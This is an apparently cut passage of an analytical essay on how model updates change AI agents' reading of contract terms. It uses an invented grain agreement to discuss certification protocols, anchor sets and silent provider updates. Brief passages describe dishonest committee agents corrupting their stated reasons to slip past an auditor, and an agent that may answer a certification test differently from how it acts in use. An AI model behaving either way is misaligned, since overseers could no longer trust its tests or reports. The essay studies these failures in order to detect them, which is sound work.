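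A model can get worse at predicting newer text without making more wrong decisions about it, so Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured performance on eight tasks in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on labelled text from one period and tested it on text from others. For each period separating the training and test data, its F1 score (out of 100) fell by 7.7 points when identifying a US politician's party from a tweet, about 1 point when classifying names in tweets, and only 0.3 points when predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The first two tasks both use tweets, so the source of the text can't fully explain the differences. How fast a term becomes outdated may depend more on the judgment it requires than on the kind of document it appears in.

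The losses ran in both directions, as these F1 scores for the party task show.

| Fine-tuned on tweets from | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

An agreement signed in 2015 and read by a later model is comparable to the 2015 tweets, which the model fine-tuned on newer labels classified about as well as a coin toss would. Further training on unlabelled 2015 tweets before the fine-tuning raised its score only to 47.2. The party task is an extreme case, and Luu and colleagues do not separate changes in meaning from other causes. For example, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and the ratio had reversed by 2020.

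### How retraining brings new usage into an old agreement

Engineers usually retrain a model on newer text to help it handle current language. The agreement keeps its old wording, so retraining can make the model worse at reading it. Suppose 90% of the uses of "sound" in the supplier's first training set mean "undamaged". A new quality label then spreads through the grain trade, and in the next training set only 40% of uses have that meaning, while the rest mean "sustainably grown". The words around "sound" in the agreement favour the old sense by two to one.

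A reader combining these figures by Bayes' rule would start with odds of 9 to 1 for the old sense, double them to 18 to 1, and be 95% confident in it. After the change, the starting odds would be 4 to 6, which double to 4 to 3, so confidence would fall to 57%. If a definition in the agreement favoured the old sense by 50 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, confidence would still be 97% after the change. Language models don't literally carry out this calculation, but it shows why new usage is more likely to change how a model reads a short clause with little context than a well-defined one.

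It may be possible to approximate a model from an earlier year. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned versions of the language model T5 on text from single years, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a "time vector" for each year. Performance fell roughly linearly with the number of years between the training and test text, and vectors from nearby years were more similar. On the party task, averaging the vectors for the first and last years gave an F1 of 0.78 on the years in between, compared with about 0.69 for either vector alone and 0.83 for models tuned on the right year. A supplier with text from before and after the signing could therefore approximate a model of the signing year, provided it could alter the model's weights. Such a model would reflect general usage in that year, which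 may differ from what the parties meant.

GPT-2 and T5 are much smaller and older than the models that agents now use, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but some evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a lexicon of 19 English words, such as "snowflake", that gained a derogatory sense while keeping a neutral one. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2025) as finding that current language models tend to treat words that are offensive today, but were not in the past, as if they had always been offensive. To avoid this bias, they gave their model the dictionary definitions and hid the word itself, but they assumed the bias existed and did not measure it. Developers also train models to be cautious about slurs, so the finding may not apply to commercial terms.

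### Ranking the terms of a draft

The law of conformity predicts that "fumonisin" will change fast, but Hamilton and colleagues analysed only words that occurred more than 500 times in both of the decades being compared, which excludes many technical terms. The word also appears in a narrow range of contexts, which the law of innovation associates with slow change. Its meaning depends more on chemistry than on everyday usage. Zichert and Simons (2026) point out in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* that scientific concepts are also tied to instruments and experimental systems, so a change in them may not appear in the vocabulary. The better reason for caution is that a model has probably seen few examples of the word. The drafter should treat "fumonisin" as uncertain and test how the models apply it, without assuming that it will shift.

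The evidence for common words is stronger, since the word2vec averages show them changing more slowly across real decades, and this pattern doesn't appear in random batches. But these averages describe general usage, so a common word like "days" can be stable by this measure and still leave unsettled whether ten days includes Sundays or in which time zone a day ends. A payment can depend on either.

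The law of innovation predicts that words with several senses, such as "sound", are more likely to shift, but that law has the weakest statistical support. Single word vectors also represent these words poorly because, as Zichert and Simons note, they merge all the senses into one representation. The quality label example shows a more practical concern, that a retrained model can misread a word in more ways when it has several senses in current use. The drafter can find those senses in a dictionary, without any vectors.

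A drafter might therefore rank "sound" as the most likely to shift, "fumonisin" second and "day" last, with little confidence in the order. The studies followed public usage over decades, or small models over years, and none tested the terms of a contract. Their results can't be used to distinguish a 2% chance of a shift from a 4% chance, whereas the sums of money that depend on two terms may differ a hundredfold. Drafters will usually do better to start with the terms that would cost the most if they shifted, and to use frequency and the number of senses only to choose between terms with similar stakes.

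## Recording a term's meaning and testing it again after an update

Once the parties have picked the terms whose change in meaning would do the most harm, they need a record of how each side applies those terms and a repeatable test. The certification protocol of Schoenegger and colleagues provides both. It compares two agents' verdicts on shared cases rather than their internal representations, an approach that draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960).

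### How the protocol certifies a term

The parties first collect events, which are inputs that both agents can examine, such as images, transactions or batches of grain. Each event has a permanent public identifier. For each term, a program shows both agents the same events, and each agent assents, dissents or gives a neutral verdict on whether the term applies. The program records the agent, event, term and verdict in a public ledger whose entries nobody can alter, so a third party with access to the events can check the result. If the parties expect model updates, each entry should also name the model version, because the published format identifies the agent but not its version.

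The program then counts the events on which at least one agent assented or dissented (n), those on which both did (k), and those on which one assented and the other dissented (c). The observed contradiction rate is p̂ = c/k. Since a small sample can understate the true rate, the program calculates an upper bound on it, the Wilson bound:

u = [p̂ + z²/(2k) + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k)

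The value of z depends on the confidence the parties want and is 1.645 for 95%. The program certifies the term if u is no higher than an agreed tolerance and coverage, k/n, is above an agreed floor. The floor excludes terms on which the two agents rarely both commit themselves.

With a tolerance of 5% and 95% confidence, two contradictions in 100 comparisons give a bound of about 5.9%, so the term fails. Four contradictions in 200 comparisons is the same rate, but the bound is about 4.4%, so the term passes. If there are no contradictions, the formula reduces to z²/(k + z²), and 52 comparisons are enough for the term to pass.

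The familiar Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k), would not work here because it shrinks to zero width when a test finds no errors, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out. A single matching verdict would then be enough to certify a term. The Wilson bound avoids this but is still an approximation. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared it with the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, whose coverage is never below the stated confidence level. For low rates the Wilson upper bound is usually conservative, but its coverage sometimes falls below the stated level, as it does in the 52-case test. Two agents that contradict each other in 5% of cases would pass that test about 7% of the time (0.95⁵²), instead of the intended 5%. A careful buyer would therefore ask for the 59 comparisons without a contradiction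 that the exact bound requires.

### Simulations and a test on language models

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with a vocabulary of six colour terms. Each run used 400 events to certify terms and 600 to check the result, with a tolerance of 5%, 95% confidence and a coverage floor of 10%. Random noise turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest. The table shows disagreement when the agents used all six terms and when they used only certified ones.

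| Difference between the agents | All terms | Certified terms only | Terms certified (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Some terms differ | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Randomly different meanings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

When the agents' meanings were random, the protocol correctly certified nothing in 95 of 100 runs. The agents in the top row applied every term by the same rule, yet more than a third of the terms failed. This can happen because, under the Wilson formula, a term with a true contradiction rate of 2% passes 40% of the time with 100 comparisons, 63% with 200 and 94% with 400. Failing certification on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that two agents understand a term differently.

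In another simulation, the meaning of a term changed for one agent partway through. When the agents kept using the original list of certified terms, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. When the program recertified the terms by testing them again on fresh cases, it found the changed term and removed it, and disagreement returned to about 2%. The list shrank from an average of 4.4 terms to 3.5. Even at its highest, average disagreement was below the 5% tolerance, because agreement on the stable terms offset disagreement on the changed one, so a party that monitored only the average would have missed the change.

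The protocol can also restore a lost term through renegotiation, in which one agent adopts the other's reading and both retake the test. This brought the list back up to 4.0 terms.

The test on real language models was much smaller. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 150 examples each, with labels chosen to make them disagree about content moderation. They raised the tolerance to 6% and certified terms on up to 120 scenarios. Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, with contradiction rates of 0% and 2%. Disagreement on 50 new scenarios fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with only these two. But two terms and 50 scenarios give at most 100 comparisons, so the 2.6% represents no more than two or three contradictions.

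The terms that failed were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", and a moderation agreement would need most of them. Restricting the agents to certified terms lowers disagreement partly by removing words the parties could use to state their duties. If "contaminated" fails its test, the parties have to repair the term or replace it with something they apply the same way, such as a toxin reading, because the grain buyer can't just drop it from the agreement.

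### Why the changed grain term still passes

The published experiments don't include a rare term with high stakes, so this example applies the protocol's formula to the invented grain agreement. Suppose the buyer's model hasn't changed and still labels the original 60 of the 1,000 test batches contaminated. The supplier's updated model no longer labels 20 of those batches contaminated, but it adds 5 others, so the two models disagree on 25 batches. That is a contradiction rate of 2.5%, with an upper bound of about 3.4%. "Contaminated" therefore passes at a tolerance of 5%, even though a third of the batches it used to cover no longer go into quarantine.

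If the term had covered only 30 of the 1,000 batches, the supplier's model could have stopped applying it altogether and the protocol would still have certified the term, because 30 contradictions give a bound of 4.0%.

Neutral verdicts make the problem worse. Suppose the new model answers "neutral" on the 20 dropped batches instead of dissenting. Only the 5 added batches then count as contradictions, out of 980 comparisons, so the bound falls to 1.0%. Coverage is 98%, far above the 10% floor used in the simulations. If the supplier quarantines a batch only when its model assents, the same 20 batches still go unquarantined, even though the certificate shows a lower bound.

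The remedy is to run a separate test on the cases the term originally covered and count any verdict other than assent as a loss. In the example, 20 losses in 60 cases give an upper bound of 44%, so the term fails by a wide margin. The protocol permits this test because it allows a different set of events for each term.

Medical laboratories use a similar measure when they compare a new yes-or-no test with an established one. Westgard, a training resource for laboratories, separates positive agreement from negative agreement. Positive agreement is the share of the old test's positives that are also positive on the new test, and negative agreement is the share of the old test's negatives that are also negative on the new one. For the grain models, positive agreement is 67% and negative agreement is 99.5%.

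Another common measure, Cohen's kappa, adjusts overall agreement for the matches expected by chance. It is 0.75 for the grain models, which at least suggests a problem, but it doesn't show whether the update dropped batches or added them. Kappa is also hard to interpret when a category is rare. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives an example in which observed agreement is high but kappa is negative.

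A test on covered cases needs more than the minimum number of cases. With 60 cases and a tolerance of 5%, the supplier passes only if its model loses none, because a single loss raises the bound to 7.1%. The table shows how many losses larger tests allow at the same tolerance, and how often they would pass a good model, meaning one that loses 1% of covered cases.

| Covered cases tested | Losses allowed | Chance that a model losing 1% passes | Batches needed if the term covers 6% |
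|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0 | 59% | about 870 |
| 87 | 1 | 78% | 1,450 |
| 118 | 2 | 88% | about 1,970 |
| 175 | 4 | 97% | about 2,920 |

For a term that covers six cases in a thousand, the last column would be ten times as large. The parties would probably have to collect covered cases deliberately, from old incidents or laboratory stores, instead of relying on a random sample.

The covered cases also have to be selected using the old model, the buyer's model or an outside standard. If the supplier selected the batches that its new model labels contaminated, the test would include 45 batches, 40 of which match the old verdicts. It would miss all 20 batches that the old model labeled contaminated and the new one does not.

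The supplier may want a similar test on the 940 clean batches, because additions cost it money. The 5 additions there give an upper bound of 1.1% on the rate of additions. A 5% tolerance would be too loose for this group, since it could add 47 quarantines to the original 60. The two groups need separate tolerances, based on the consequences of a mistake in each.

### Keeping an anchor set

The ledger entries from signing can serve as an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with recorded verdicts on which the parties test later models. Recertification, by contrast, uses fresh cases and compares the two agents as they are now, so it cannot detect a change that both agents share. Suppose the supplier and the buyer both move to the same new model. They will agree on all 1,000 batches, the bound will be under 0.3%, and recertification will succeed, even though both have stopped applying "contaminated"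 to a third of the original cases. Comparing either model's new verdicts with those in the anchor set would reveal the change.

An anchor set contains no examples of crops or toxins that appeared after signing. If its cases end up in the supplier's training data, the new model may reproduce those 1,000 verdicts while applying a different rule to everything else. The parties therefore need recertification too, and it would help to withhold part of the anchor set from the supplier.

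For each case, the parties should store whatever the models received as input, because a verdict on "batch 417" is useless once the grain is gone if nobody kept its readings or photographs. They should also store the model's instructions, since a changed prompt can alter a verdict as easily as a changed model can. Borderline batches are especially worth including because a new threshold affects them first and might not change the verdicts on obviously clean or obviously mouldy grain.

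Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A term with a harmless true contradiction rate of 2%, tested every month on 400 fresh comparisons, fails about 6% of its tests and is slightly more likely than not to fail at least once in a year. A sensible response to one failure would be to run a larger test, and to suspend the term in the meantime only if a wrong verdict would be dangerous.

### Compound terms and context

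The protocol certifies single terms, but duties usually depend on several at once. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents might each pass the test for "high" and "risk" and still disagree about "high-risk". Errors can also add up. Suppose the supplier must quarantine any batch that is "contaminated", "unprocessed" and "intended for food", and that each term has a contradiction rate of 5%. The agents could then disagree about the duty in up to 15% of cases. Each certificate also has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is up to 15%. The parties can avoid both problems by testing the whole condition as if it were one term.

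Context raises a similar problem. "Sensitive" may mean one thing in medicine and another in politics. If one agent distinguishes the two uses and the other doesn't, Schoenegger and colleagues expect the term to fail the test, which would correctly warn the parties. But the term will fail only if the test includes enough cases of each kind. If 3% of the events are medical and the agents contradict each other on all of them, the bound over 1,000 events is 4.0% and "sensitive" passes. As before, the remedy is to test each important context separately.

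The certificate also assumes that agents answer the test as they would answer in use, which a strategic agent might not do.

### Renegotiation and the party with more verdicts

When a term fails, the protocol adopts the reading of the agent with more recorded assents and dissents, on the grounds that this agent's practice is better established. Schoenegger and colleagues call such an agent more "entrenched" and present the rule as a simple heuristic that some applications may need to replace.

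Favoring the party with the most recorded verdicts is a poor rule for the grain agreement. The supplier's agent examines every batch, while the buyer's may check only a few, so the supplier would nearly always win. It would win even after changing its model, because the old model's verdicts would still count. If the ledger records model versions, the parties can count verdicts by version instead. The supplier's old model then has the most verdicts, and its reading matches the buyer's. A party could still raise its count by running more tests or avoiding neutral verdicts, but neither would make its reading more faithful to the agreement.

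There is also some evidence that heavy use by AI agents does little to stabilise a word's meaning. In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied eight weeks of posts on MoltBook, a forum whose members are all AI agents. New words spread widely there; more than 521 agents adopted "crustafarian", for example, a name for followers of a religion that agents had founded. Yet the average word vector moved by 0.226 from week to week, compared with 0.120 on Reddit. In the human communities, how far a word moved in one period also helped predict how far it would move in the next, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that past usage constrains present usage. They found no significant pattern of this kind on MoltBook.

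The size of the gap is uncertain. A different method, which compares individual uses of the fastest-drifting words, gave 0.093 for MoltBook and 0.081 for Reddit. MoltBook's figure also stayed high when Lin and colleagues shuffled the text among the weeks, so some of the apparent drift is probably unrelated to time. Although the study concerns words in forum posts rather than verdicts on shared cases, it gives a reason to doubt that a long record of use makes an agent's reading of a term stable.

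### Certifying a single decision

The protocol tests a term in advance, on many cases. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to certify one decision at a time, which could suit a dispute over a particular batch. A committee of agents examines a claim, and each agent submits a verdict and its reasons. The experiments used ten agents, up to two of them dishonest, and a certificate needed five signatures.

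If at least five agents share the leading verdict and their reasons are similar enough, the committee issues a "semantic commit", which records the verdict and a numerical summary of the reasoning. If only the verdict has enough support, it issues a "verdict commit". Otherwise it aborts. Recording reasons could help with agreed terms, because two models can give the same verdict while following different rules.

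Xu and colleagues prove, however, that checking the reasons doesn't let a committee certify more decisions with the same guarantee of a correct majority. Under the strict version of their rule, a semantic commit requires seven agents with the same verdict and similar reasons. That leaves at most three agents with any other verdict, so the leading verdict is ahead by at least four. Two dishonest agents can't produce a lead of more than two, so a certificate based on verdicts alone would have been just as safe. On 50 fact-checking tasks, the two methods certified the same decisions.

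Xu and colleagues' original rule was less safe. In one task, five honest agents judged the evidence insufficient and three judged that it supported the claim. Two dishonest agents sided with the three, which tied the vote at five each. A fixed tie-breaking rule favoured "support", so the committee certified the verdict of the honest minority. Xu and colleagues now require a lead of at least one vote. They have also withdrawn an earlier claim about the safety of checking reasons, because the attacks they had used could not test it.

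Newer attacks kept the honest verdict and corrupted only the reasons. A language model trained to compare meanings caught at most 8% of these attacks when allowed to reject 5% of honest submissions, while a count of shared words caught 38 to 80%. Honest agents explained themselves in such varied ways that corrupted reasons seldom stood out. An attacker who copied the honest agents' vocabulary would probably defeat the word count too.

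The numerical summary is weakest at detecting changes of scope, which matter most for an agreed term. Raising the threshold for "contaminated" from 8 units to 10 is one such change. Xu and colleagues tested whether an auditor with only the summary could tell a faithful account of the committee's reasoning from an altered one. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the auditor caught 29% of accounts with substituted reasoning, but only 10% of those that changed the scope of the conclusion, for example by widening a time range.

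The format of the answers mattered more than the method of comparing them. When agents answered in up to six words instead of explaining freely, the typical distance between an honest answer and the rest fell from 0.430 to 0.020, while corrupted answers stayed about as far away as before. This comparison covered only eight tasks and used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. For the grain agreement, the result suggests asking each model to report the toxin it found, the level and the threshold it applied in fixed fields. The parties could then compare the entries directly and see a change from 8 to 10.

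## How far real model updates change judgments

The number of anchor cases the parties need, and how often they should retest them, depend on how much real updates change a model's verdicts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou started this line of research in 2023, when they compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. Newer studies repeat their questions more often and control more of the conditions. None of them tests a contract term, but most give a model a similar task, which is to sort or score cases under instructions that stay the same while the model changes.

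### Essay graders that became stricter or more lenient

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested language models as graders of student essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, and eleven of them also graded 1,400 essays in English. Each model graded each essay three times under fixed instructions. Five comparisons were between an older model and its successor. The table shows how far the average score for the Brazilian essays moved, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and how well each version's scores correlated with human scores.

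| Update | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce, and they had no common direction. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so a party can't predict an update's effect from the effect of the previous one.

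The correlations hardly moved, and none fell. The new versions ranked the essays about as well as the old ones, but they gave different marks for the same work. A party that checked only the correlation would have approved all five updates. Sunkavalli had expected quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, to stay flat too. It changed in four of the five updates, so it can reveal a shift, but not the shift's direction or size.

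A change in severity matters for an agreed term because a duty usually starts at some cut-off. Suppose a model in the invented grain agreement rates each batch from 0 to 1,000 for contamination, and the supplier quarantines any batch that reaches a cut-off. The ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 180, roughly that of the human essay scores, and 60 batches in every 1,000 reach the cut-off. If an update lowers every rating by 133 points and the cut-off stays the same, only about 11 in 1,000 still reach it. Even a drop of 19 points, the smallest in the table, would cut the number to 48.

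Moving the cut-off to compensate corrects only some of the errors. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on the old Nova Lite's scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to correct the model's average score. This reduced wrong fails to 10% of essays but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%, because the model and the human graders still disagreed about individual essays.

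Detecting a shift took much less work than correcting it. When both versions scored the same 20 essays, a paired t-test (which checks whether the average difference per essay is distinguishable from zero) detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. A score carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict, so the grain parties could detect small shifts with fewer anchor cases if they recorded a contamination score as well as a verdict for each case.

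The study is a preprint by one independent author, who added the monitoring test after registering the plan. All the models ran on one company's servers, so an apparent change in a model may partly come from a change in the software that runs it.

### Right answers that an update loses

A negative flip is a case that the old model judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the update loses:

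NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right)

If all 1,000 of the old grain model's verdicts were right, the rate is 2.5% across all batches but 33% across the contaminated ones, so the parties should again measure the covered cases separately. They also need a correct answer for each case, such as a laboratory result.

Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips in small models with downloadable weights in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. The table gives the negative flip rate for five updates, with the percentage-point change in overall accuracy in brackets. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions, GSM8K contains easier mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and MBPP contains programming tasks.

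| Update | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

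Overall accuracy rose in all but one of these cases, yet every updated model missed some questions that its predecessor had answered correctly. Llama 3.1 solved many more MATH problems than Llama 3 but failed a fifth of those Llama 3 had solved.

The MMLU-Pro rates probably overstate how much knowledge the updates lost. Llama 3 answered only about 32% of those questions correctly, and a guess among ten options is right 10% of the time. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, about 24% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. An updated model that guessed again on those questions would get nine-tenths of them wrong, which alone gives a negative flip rate of about 22%. This crude estimate suggests that much of the 29% comes from questions the old model couldn't answer reliably either.

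Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict which cases would flip. They tested the model's confidence and several measures of how much the two versions' outputs or internal states differed. The new model's low confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions, while comparisons of the two versions helped more often with code and harder mathematics.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. Choosing those cases by the new model's confidence caught 40% of the negative flips for one update on GSM8K, but none for another update on a small set of programming tasks. The grain parties therefore can't rely on the new model's low confidence to find the batches it has started to misjudge. If the parties still have the old model, running both on the same batches is safer.

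### How much a model disagrees with itself

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so one version can give two verdicts on the same batch. Kaplan (2026) reports in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. The invented grain update changed only 2.5% of verdicts, and a model that inconsistent could change as many without any update, so the buyer should start the diagnosis by rerunning the old model.

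Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, separated lasting changes from random ones by asking each version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. The method comes from clinical psychology, where it shows whether a patient has improved by more than the measurement error of a test. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, the index is

RCI = (p₂ − p₁)/S

where S is the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

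Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to 3, but performance changed reliably on 21% and 28% of questions, respectively, with nearly as many getting worse as better. For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared single answers generated with randomness switched off. This comparison missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show were within random variation. Sheng and Lu's flip rates come from single answers of this kind.

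The index counts too many changes as reliable on questions a model answers inconsistently, because it uses one value of S for all questions in a comparison. For the Llama pair, a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions get a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers differ by at least two about half the time by chance. The exact share of changed questions is therefore uncertain. But most of the changes were much larger than two answers in ten, with a median of five for Llama and nine for Qwen.

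### What an agent promises and what it does

An agent can keep its stated commitments through an update and still act differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models from different developers the same role description, memories and rules. In 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields, the agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, chose an action in a workplace scenario, and then faced pushback on its choice. A fourth model scored the answers.

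All three models strongly committed to the rules in every run, but after the pushback Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. A buyer that asked the supplier's agent whether it still meant to quarantine contaminated batches would have got the same reassuring answer whichever of the three models it used.

Compliance differed by 3.3 points between Gemma and GLM, 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, and 0.7 between GLM and DeepSeek. The 0.7-point difference is no larger than the variation Kang and colleagues found when they reloaded the same model. The evidence for the 2.5-point difference is weak, since its 95% interval starts at 0.1 and they did not correct for testing several pairs. These swaps were also between models from different developers, so they don't show how much an ordinary upgrade would change compliance.

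Models with similar average compliance can also fail in different runs. If GLM and DeepSeek broke the rules in entirely different runs, replacing one with the other would change the outcome in almost 12% of runs, even though average compliance would change by only 0.7 points.

The written role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. Kang and colleagues also told the agent that its infrastructure had changed and that it should keep to its established principles. This made no significant difference to any model, so a supplier probably can't preserve an agent's conduct just by adding a reminder to its prompt.

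Kaplan tested a more careful way to measure changes in a model's disposition, its stable tendency to do things like refuse harmful requests or accept correction. The method first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. It then measures models with known amounts of harmful training to find the smallest change it can detect. When it finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed.

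For the second step, Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying how much of the advice was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved about as well as a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but when reasoning was off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

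This was deliberate damage rather than an ordinary update, and it concerned dispositions rather than the meaning of a term. The grain parties still have reason to test the model with the settings it will run with in practice. A supplier that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could change the model's behaviour without updating the model.

### Memory that one model wrote and another reads

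Agents often store what they learn outside the model, so a new model uses the old one's records. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with 48 invented histories and 160 questions about each. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each turned the histories into records, then answered questions using their own records and the other model's.

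When the memory was free-text notes, switching the model that wrote them raised the reader's accuracy by 9.9 points in one direction of the switch and lowered it by 13.3 in the other. The main cause was probably what each writer left out. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 65%. When the models instead filled in fixed fields, such as project, deadline and date, switching the writer changed accuracy by only 0.04 points. However, fixed fields can store only the facts that someone planned for.

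Goyal and Ray then tried to repair the notes. Rewriting them without the original history never restored 90% of the performance that the new model had with its own notes. With the original history, repair succeeded for 34 of the 48 histories in one direction. The study covers only one pair of models, but no reader can recover a fact that the notes omit. If the supplier's agent has summarised the grain agreement as "quarantine bad batches", a new model can't reconstruct the original definition from the summary. The supplier should keep the full text and the recorded verdicts for each new model to read.

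### Why a pinned name doesn't guarantee pinned behaviour

The usual protection against a silent update is version pinning, which means specifying by name the model version that an agreement or program uses. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends calling a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" instead of "gpt-4o", an alias that the provider can point at a newer model. Providers routinely make such changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that Google says its auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model, and that DeepSeek has moved the name "deepseek-chat" through a series of versions.

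A dated name prevents this kind of change, but the weights are only one part of a hosted model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers also change safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that programs call. It cites an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides the broadest evidence. It describes hourly monitoring of 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. At each check, a program requested a single token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. The monitoring found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. Of these changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, where a customer might expect the most stability. A host can change such a model's numerical precision or software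 without altering the published weights. The method can detect changes too small to alter a verdict, so the 37 changes did not necessarily all affect judgments.

Hidden instructions can have a much larger effect. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) compares the scores Grok 4 gave a piece of pseudo-science in two sessions in autumn 2025. On the website, the average rose from 33 to 71 within two weeks, with no documented version change. Through the API, the interface that programs use, it was about 25 both times. The cause may have been a new system prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model, but the company published no explanation. If a buyer and a supplier used "Grok 4" through different channels, their verdicts could have diverged even though their contract named a single model.

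The evidence that dated versions change is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports that a dated version of GPT-4o produced a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June, and attributes the difference to a silent update. But the requests went through an intermediary, all eight of those June runs gave exactly zero, and the effect returned on 27 June through a different intermediary. A fault in the first connection or in the data would explain these results at least as well as an update would.

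A stricter form of pinning identifies a version by a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. *Silent Updates* found that the hosting company Replicate already does this and keeps old versions available, which matters because the parties can't rerun a withdrawn model. The provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 between the study's Portuguese and English tests. The grain parties should record the old model's verdicts while they still can, whether or not their contract requires pinning.

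### Changed concept, changed skill or random variation

A changed verdict can have three causes. The model's concept may have changed, so it applies a different rule, such as a toxin threshold of 10 units instead of 8. Its skill may have changed, so it applies the old rule but assesses the evidence more or less accurately. Or the verdict may have varied at random, and another run could reverse it. The studies differ in which of these causes they can tell apart.

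| Design | Separates random variation from lasting change? | Separates skill from concept? |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from each version (Sheng and Lu) | No | No |
| Repeated answers from each version (Cacioli) | Yes | No |
| Repeated scores on cases that people have also scored (Sunkavalli) | Yes | Partly |

The essay study comes closest to separating a change in skill from a change in concept. Successive versions ranked essays about equally well, but the standard for a given mark changed. That looks more like a changed concept of a good essay than a loss of skill, though it isn't proof, because a new version could rank essays equally well based on different qualities. In mathematics the correct answer is fixed, so a reliable loss of right answers is better evidence of changed skill.

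Another possible cause is a tendency to favor a particular word or position when answering. When a model is asked whether it approves of an action, approving also means saying "yes" and often choosing the option listed first. Huang (2026) separated these factors in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by asking ten recent models about the same moral dilemmas in many forms, swapping "approve" for "oppose", changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels.

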